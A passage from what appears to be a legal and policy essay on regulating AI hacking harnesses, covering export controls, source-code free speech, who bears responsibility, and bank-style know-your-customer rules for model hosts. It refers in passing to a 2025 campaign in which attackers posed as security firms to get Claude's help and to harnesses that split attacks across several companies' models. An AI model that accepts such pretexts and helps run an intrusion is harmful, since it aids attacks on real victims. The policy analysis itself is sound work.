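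The department has not said why the order covered the models and not the harness that Anthropic had already published. The reported concern was a way around one model's safeguards, and a harness has no such safeguards. There was also a practical reason, since Anthropic could switch off both models the same day, but copies of the harness were already on other people's computers.

A similar letter would probably not cover published harness code, because the licensing rules apply to items that are subject to the export regulations, and published software generally is not. However, if the terms of Anthropic's repository restrict redistribution, the government could argue that the code does not count as published. Separate rules that restrict what Americans may do to support foreign military intelligence, even with uncontrolled software, could also apply. The tools that Anthropic gave only to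 trusted security teams were not public, so they have weaker protection than the repository.

The government could try to rewrite the exclusion for published software, but the change would face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which arose from export limits on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court also accepted that the government may regulate what code does, so the outcome for a hacking harness is uncertain.

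### Control, publication and know-your-customer rules

Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control works well for hosted models. In the 2025 campaign, the group controlled the framework and Anthropic controlled access to Claude, so it makes sense to hold the group responsible for the attack and Anthropic for how it responded to signs of it. Responsibility is harder to assign in the 2026 tests because two companies shared control and neither checked that the environment was offline. Companies that share control should each have to make sure that somebody does the essential checks.

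If the principle is based only on who has control when the harm happens, a company could shed responsibility by posting a harness or releasing model weights, since it would no longer control them. A company that kept its model on its own servers and monitored it would have more to answer for than one that gave the model away. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging a decision on what the person knew, or should have known, at the time. By that standard, Anthropic would answer for whether it tested the harness properly before posting it, but not for an unexpected gain in the capabilities of somebody else's model two years later.

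Banking law could serve as a template for regulating AI models after their release. Banks must verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government. A similar law for AI would require model hosts to verify their users, watch for suspicious activity and report it. Anthropic and OpenAI already verify the users in their access tiers, but they do so voluntarily and under rules they can change.

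Identity checks might have hindered the 2025 group, which claimed to work for security firms. Claude had no good way to test that claim, but a company can ask an account holder for documents. A state-sponsored group could respond by using stolen identities or a front company. Fraudulent accounts have got past Anthropic before, so monitoring may be more valuable than the initial check. Anthropic says the 2025 attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

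Reporting could help when a harness divides an attack among several companies' models. American law protects banks that share information with each other about suspected money laundering. With similar protection, AI hosts could warn each other about suspicious customers and compare records.

These duties might lead AI hosts to close the accounts of volunteer maintainers or researchers in poorer countries, as banks sometimes do with customers who are more trouble to check than they are worth. A law could reduce this problem by requiring checks only for risky security work and giving rejected users an appeal to someone outside the company. Hosts would also have to keep more sensitive data about their customers' code.

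The banking comparison is weakest for downloads. GitHub could require identification before each download, but once one person reposted the code elsewhere, others could get it without identifying themselves.

A know-your-customer law might achieve the most by covering companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. Otherwise, an attacker whom Anthropic turns away could take the same harness to a host that doesn't check who its customers are.
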